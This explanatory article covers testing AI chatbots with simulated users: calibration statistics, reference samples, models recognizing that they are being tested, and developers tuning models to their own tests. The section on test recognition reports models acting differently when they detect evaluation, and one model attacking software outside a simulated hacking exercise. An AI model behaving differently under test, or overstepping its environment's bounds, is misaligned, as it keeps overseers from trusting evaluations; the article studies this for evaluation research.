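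Hullman and colleagues cite a less extreme demonstration in which predictions were also 90% accurate, but the resulting estimates were off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. More simulated data would make those intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value.

To rule out such errors, evaluators would need to know how people respond in the new setting, and then they would hardly need the simulator. Hullman and colleagues still see uses for simulation. Researchers can use it to decide which studies to run with people, or combine simulated and human results through what they call statistical calibration.

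### Correcting a simulated failure rate

The simplest form of calibration estimates the simulator's average error from a small human sample and removes it from a large simulated one. Let Y be 1 if a person has an unsafe outcome and 0 if not, and let S be the same for a simulated user given the same case. Across all cases, it is always true that:

mean of Y = mean of S + mean of (Y − S)

Evaluators can estimate the mean of S cheaply from many simulated cases. To estimate the mean of Y − S, they need paired cases, which both a person and a simulated user have attempted. With N simulated cases and n paired ones, the estimate is:

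corrected rate = (1/N) · Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)

Suppose simulated users have unsafe outcomes in 8% of 2,000 cases. People and simulated users then both face another 200 cases, chosen at random from the same kinds of situation. In these, people have unsafe outcomes 14% of the time and simulated users 9%. The simulated rate is 5 percentage points too low, so adding 5 points to the original 8% gives a corrected rate of 13%.

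The correction has no systematic error even if the simulator is badly biased, because the second term measures the bias. What a better simulator adds is precision. If the two samples are separate, the standard error (SE) is:

SE² = Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n

Suppose the average difference of 5 points arose because only the person had an unsafe outcome in 16 of the 200 pairs, and only the simulated user did in 6. The variance of the differences is 22/200 − 0.05² = 0.1075. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00054, and the 2,000 simulated cases add 0.08 · 0.92 / 2,000, or about 0.00004. The standard error is the square root of the total, 2.4 percentage points.

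The 200 people alone would give an estimate of 14% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the simulations have added almost nothing. Even an unlimited number of simulations would reduce the standard error only to 2.3 points. A simulator with the same average error would help much more if it agreed more closely with people on individual cases.

| Pairs where only the person had an unsafe outcome | Pairs where only the simulated user did | Standard error (points) | People needed for the same precision without simulation |
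|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1.8 | about 370 |
| 16 | 6 | 2.4 | about 210 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.8 | about 155 |

All three simulators have the same bias, and correcting it gives an estimate of 13% each time. But the first simulator makes the data from the 200 people nearly twice as informative, while the third makes the estimate less precise than it would be without the simulations.

Hullman and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

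corrected rate = mean of Y − λ · (mean of S in the paired cases − mean of S in the other cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ to 0 leaves out the simulations. Evaluators choose the λ that gives the smallest standard error. For the simulator with 16 and 6 disagreements, the best value is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 13.5% and a standard error of 2.2 points. With enough data, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from people alone.

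Adding simulated responses to human data has so far brought modest gains. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, or about 13%. In two large surveys, the gain was up to 14%. People are hard to predict case by case, and the simulators did not predict them well enough to replace many participants.

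The paired cases must represent the cases the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and the developer must not have used them to train the simulator. Small samples can also miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 comes to harm, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 participants will, and the evaluator then can't use the paired cases to learn about harms the simulator misses.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents free software that applies this kind of correction to tests of AI agents, and reports a case study that needed substantially fewer human annotations for the same precision. If annotators label simulated conversations, their labels can correct a judge model's scoring errors but not the simulated user's bias, because the conversations still come from simulated users. Correcting that bias requires people to have the conversations themselves.

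### Reusing a correction

Collecting new human data for every model is expensive, so a developer might want to learn the correction once and reuse it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) works out when this reuse is valid for experiments that compare two versions of a product. The method uses past human data to learn how simulated outcomes map to human ones, then applies that mapping to new simulations.

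Correcting bias by translating simulated outcomes into human ones relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the simulated outcome and the person's background capture everything about how the chatbot versions affect people. If a new chatbot makes people lonelier in a way the simulation doesn't capture, no translation of the simulated outcomes can recover that harm. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the new simulations as in the human data.

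Evaluators can test the surrogacy assumption on past experiments. They fit the translation to some of the human data and apply it to the rest. If the assumption holds, the average error should be about zero for each version. If the translation underestimates harm from one version and overestimates harm from the other, the assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption or guarantee that it will hold for a version no one has used yet.

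In data from experiments by the media company Upworthy, uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible correction recovered the rest. But Persson and colleagues conclude that new interventions still need human checks. The correction's assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would save the most effort, such as in tests of something completely new.

A reused correction can reduce a simulator's error or increase it, depending on which question the correction came from. Using survey data, Zerhoudi estimated the simulators' error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their results on the same question in five others. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points, but subtracting the error estimated for an unrelated question typically raised it to 24.6 points. A developer who corrected a test about suicide with data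 from conversations about refunds could likewise make the result worse.

### The people in the reference sample

In the worked example, the correction moves the estimate toward the 14% found in the human participants, regardless of who they are. If they are paid to act out a task, they are proxies too, but the calculation still uses their behavior as the true value.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* argues that giving participants a goal removes the behavior that matters most in tests of persuasion. Someone paid to play a customer who wants a flight never has to decide whether to buy one. A simulator could match these participants perfectly and still be wrong about real customers.

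The shoppers in *ConvApparel* had more freedom, since they chose products to their own taste and could stop whenever they liked. But they were told to "pretend that you are shopping for yourself", and they earned their usual wage whether or not they found anything. Meshi and Goldman add that participants knew they were using an experimental prototype that might work badly. Knowing this may have made them more patient with the bad assistant than real customers would be.

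Published human results can also be wrong. Hullman and colleagues point out that many well-known findings in behavioral science have failed to replicate, yet few of the studies they reviewed considered errors in the human data. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) partly addresses this by checking findings against independent human evidence before testing whether simulated participants reproduce them. This guards against unreliable findings, but not against reliable ones that hold only in experiments and not in everyday life.

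Evaluators can get closer to real use by recruiting people who already have the problem, such as customers with a refund to claim, or by using conversations that people agree to donate. Recruiting more paid participants to act out the problem reduces sampling error but not bias. With 2,000 of them instead of 200, the standard error in the worked example would fall from 2.5 points to 0.8, but the estimate would stay near 14% even if the rate among real users were 25%.

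## What if the tested model can tell that its user is simulated?

A test can mislead even if its simulated users are realistic, because the tested model may recognize the test from other clues and behave differently. When asked, recent models are good at telling tests from real conversations, and experiments show that recognizing a test can change what they do, though not always for the better. Anthropic has made recognition less common by using more realistic scenarios, and OpenAI has brought it close to the level in real use by replaying real people's conversations. A model can also score misleadingly well without recognizing the test if its developer has tuned it to the same simulated users that test it.

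### How well models recognize tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine models to classify 1,000 conversations from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did the same with 12 newer models and 746 conversations. They asked each model up to five questions about a conversation, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in real life. The conversation's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

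Both studies report a measure called AUROC, the chance that a random test conversation scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ · P(equal scores)

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for conversations in which the model worked as an agent with software tools. In the newer study, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than its predecessors, so models released since then are probably even better.

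These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, assuming that the models answer honestly. The figures also depend on which real conversations a study includes. When six models judged real conversations from one another, all six found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so including many of those conversations would produce different figures than including few.

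System cards more often report how frequently a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1% of its runs with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it mentioned being tested and the few days Apollo had for testing.

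Models can also recognize a test without writing it down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so at least some of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open models with what they wrote. A simple classifier using the internal activity could separate test questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of what each model wrote. The correlation between the strength of the internal signal and whether a model mentioned a test was below 0.19.

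The classifier may have picked up differences in style, since test questions don't read like ordinary chat. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the test signal, three of the models mentioned tests more often, so the signal is probably related to recognizing tests. Counting remarks about tests therefore gives at best a minimum for how often models recognize them.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

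Recognizing a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently, but the distortion can be large. Suppose a model gives harmful replies in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of test conversations, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.02%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in real use will be 1.9%, which is 95 times as high.

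*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In one, researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data) to its Python code only during tests. When they shifted its internal activity toward that of real use, it added fewer. This shows that recognizing a test can control behavior, but the researchers had deliberately trained the habit. In models without such training, strengthening or weakening awareness of tests changed safety-related behavior, but the size of the change varied between models and its direction was not always the same.

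Models often behave more safely when they mention a test. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a suspicious scenario could make a model both more cautious and more likely to mention a test.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in some runs the model attacked open-source software outside the exercise. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, sometimes because it had spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether Astra's attacks are limited to such cases. In earlier security incidents that the institute cites, other companies' models went out of bounds after wrongly stating that part of a real environment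 was simulated.

A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that realizes it is in an alignment test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones.

OpenAI roughly checked whether Astra's good results came from recognizing the test. It had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness stated in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but unstated awareness still could.

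### Petri and more realistic scenarios

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, and SIM-VAIL, the test with psychiatric profiles, builds on it. As Anthropic describes it, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" about a situation or behavior to investigate. An auditor model plans a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. A judge model then scores the conversation. A mistake in any invented detail, from a customer's complaint to the contents of a file, can reveal to the tested model that it is being tested.

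Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of such clues. Some come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority or access to secrets, and evaluators can't remove these without changing what they test. Others, such as inconsistent tool results, obvious traps and implausible users, are avoidable. The overly cooperative customers that Zhou and colleagues observed would be an avoidable clue.

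Anthropic made two changes to reduce the avoidable clues. A second model now checks each of the auditor's messages for realism and can send it back for a rewrite before it reaches the tested model. Researchers also revised the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and moving opportunities to misbehave to later, less obvious points. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the recognition rate by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the realism check alone and 21.7% for the revised instructions alone. A 47.3% reduction would lower a rate of 30% to about 16%.

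This is a substantial improvement, but Anthropic measured only the awareness that models expressed. It expects unexpressed awareness to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much. Several models also took less initiative in the new scenarios. When Anthropic read the conversations, it found that some models had probably missed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, which an evaluator could mistake for good behavior.

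Making the simulated user's messages more realistic may not help much. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes language models prepared to write messages that were harder to distinguish from real ones in WildChat. When Petri's auditor used one of these models in tests of sycophancy, the individual messages were more realistic, but the full conversations were no harder to tell from real ones. The paper attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations unfolded.

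Anthropic made its tests of coding agents more realistic by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. It measured realism by showing a judge model a test conversation beside a real one and counting how often the judge picked the test as the real one. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. The tested model might still notice something the judge misses.

In the current version of Petri, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the realism check is optional, so anyone comparing results also needs to know whether the testers turned it on.

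### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses messages from real users instead of a simulated user. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model checks the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, such as lying about tools or producing prohibited sexual content. After releasing the new model, OpenAI runs the same checks on the model's real conversations and compares the results with the simulation's forecast.

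OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made its forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

In the best-known result, the simulation was 92% accurate at forecasting whether a behavior would become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind the announcement, reports that it was right in 12 of 13 cases. In all 13, the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI could compare the simulation with its older test, a set of difficult prompts. The older test got seven right. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around 92% runs from about 67% to 99%, even if the cases are independent. Across all the behaviors tracked, the simulation was 84% accurate.

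OpenAI also forecast the rates themselves, and measured the error as a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's, which engineers can probably fix.

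A simple alternative is to assume that each behavior's rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviors, but no better overall. It was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviors will change that much.

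The evidence on recognition is stronger. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, and separately checked how often the tested model's reasoning mentioned grading or oversight.

| Conversations | Classified as tests | Reasoning mentioned grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

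GPT-5.2 mostly recognized the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do.

However, the 5.1% comes from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued people's existing conversations with GPT-5.2. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that regenerating as many as nine of the latest messages did not remove the traces of the original model, so a new model might notice that it did not write the earlier replies.

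Recognition was also more common in the simulation of employees' coding tasks, where a language model had to make up tool results. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models produced the original records, so some of the difference may be due to Astra rather than the simulation. OpenAI gives more weight to another check, in which a judge model mistook Astra's simulated work for original work 42.6% of the time.

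### What replayed conversations leave out

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply, so **it can't show how a person would respond to the new model**, such as by following bad advice, asking for clarification or leaving. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts, but it was forecasting how often the model writes something unwanted, not what happens to the user afterward.

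The earlier part of each conversation also reflects the old model's behavior. Suppose a new model gradually encourages some users' delusions over 50 messages, while the old model would have challenged them early on. Few of the old conversations would have reached the point where the new model does the most harm, so replaying them would mostly miss the problem. A simulated user could keep talking to the new model, even if it didn't react quite as a person would.

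The method is also likely to miss **rare harms**. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. That would help with rare situations already in the records, but not with dangers that arise only from a new model's abilities.

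The records also can't represent **new kinds of user**. A new tool or a large improvement in ability may attract people who never used the old model, or lead existing users to ask for different things. Some current users and conversations are missing too. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which people may choose for sensitive subjects.

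The forecasts also depend on the judge model. OpenAI used the same judge before and after release, so if it misses half the cases of some behavior both times, the forecast will still look accurate. Agreement between the two results shows that the simulation predicts how many cases the judge will flag.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

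### Tuning a model to its test

Car designers know how a crash test works, even though the car can't recognize one. In 2012 IIHS, the US insurers' research group, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). Manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings from driver-side tests. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches (33 cm) farther into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. When engineers removed the bumper covers, two of the seven looked different on the two sides,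 but two others that looked symmetrical also protected the passenger's side less well.

Seven vehicles are a small sample, and some asymmetry is normal because the steering wheel and pedals need extra support. But two of the SUVs did well when IIHS repeated an older test on the passenger's side, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide and that some countries run the older test on right-hand-drive cars. Only IIHS ran the newer test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides.

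The manufacturers had still made cars safer for drivers. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS also began rating the passenger's side, and by 2023 nearly every car it tested earned a good rating on both sides. Designing for a test can bring real benefits, though perhaps not to people the test leaves out.

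AI developers can make the same mistake by training a model with the simulated users they will later use to test it. If those users volunteer every detail, the model can do well without learning to ask questions. Its score will rise, but it won't be any better at helping people who leave things out.

This can happen even without training, if a developer uses a simulator to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions all respond safely to 90% of real users, but their scores with one simulator vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some versions happen to suit that simulator better. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer will choose a version that scores about 94.6%, although it is no safer for people than the other nine. With a second simulator whose faults are unrelated to the first's, the chosen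 version would on average score 90%.

OpenAI takes some precautions against this with Astra. In its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. Good results on these tests are better evidence than good results on familiar ones, though OpenAI designed both the training and the tests.

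The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's mental-health tests, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. OpenAI says these tests helped it make its models safer, and Astra scored higher than Sol on all three topics. But OpenAI does not say whether it also trained Astra with the same simulated users, or whether the improvement holds with different ones. A developer could check whether it holds by setting aside one simulator that is not used to train the model or choose between versions, then using it once to test the final model.
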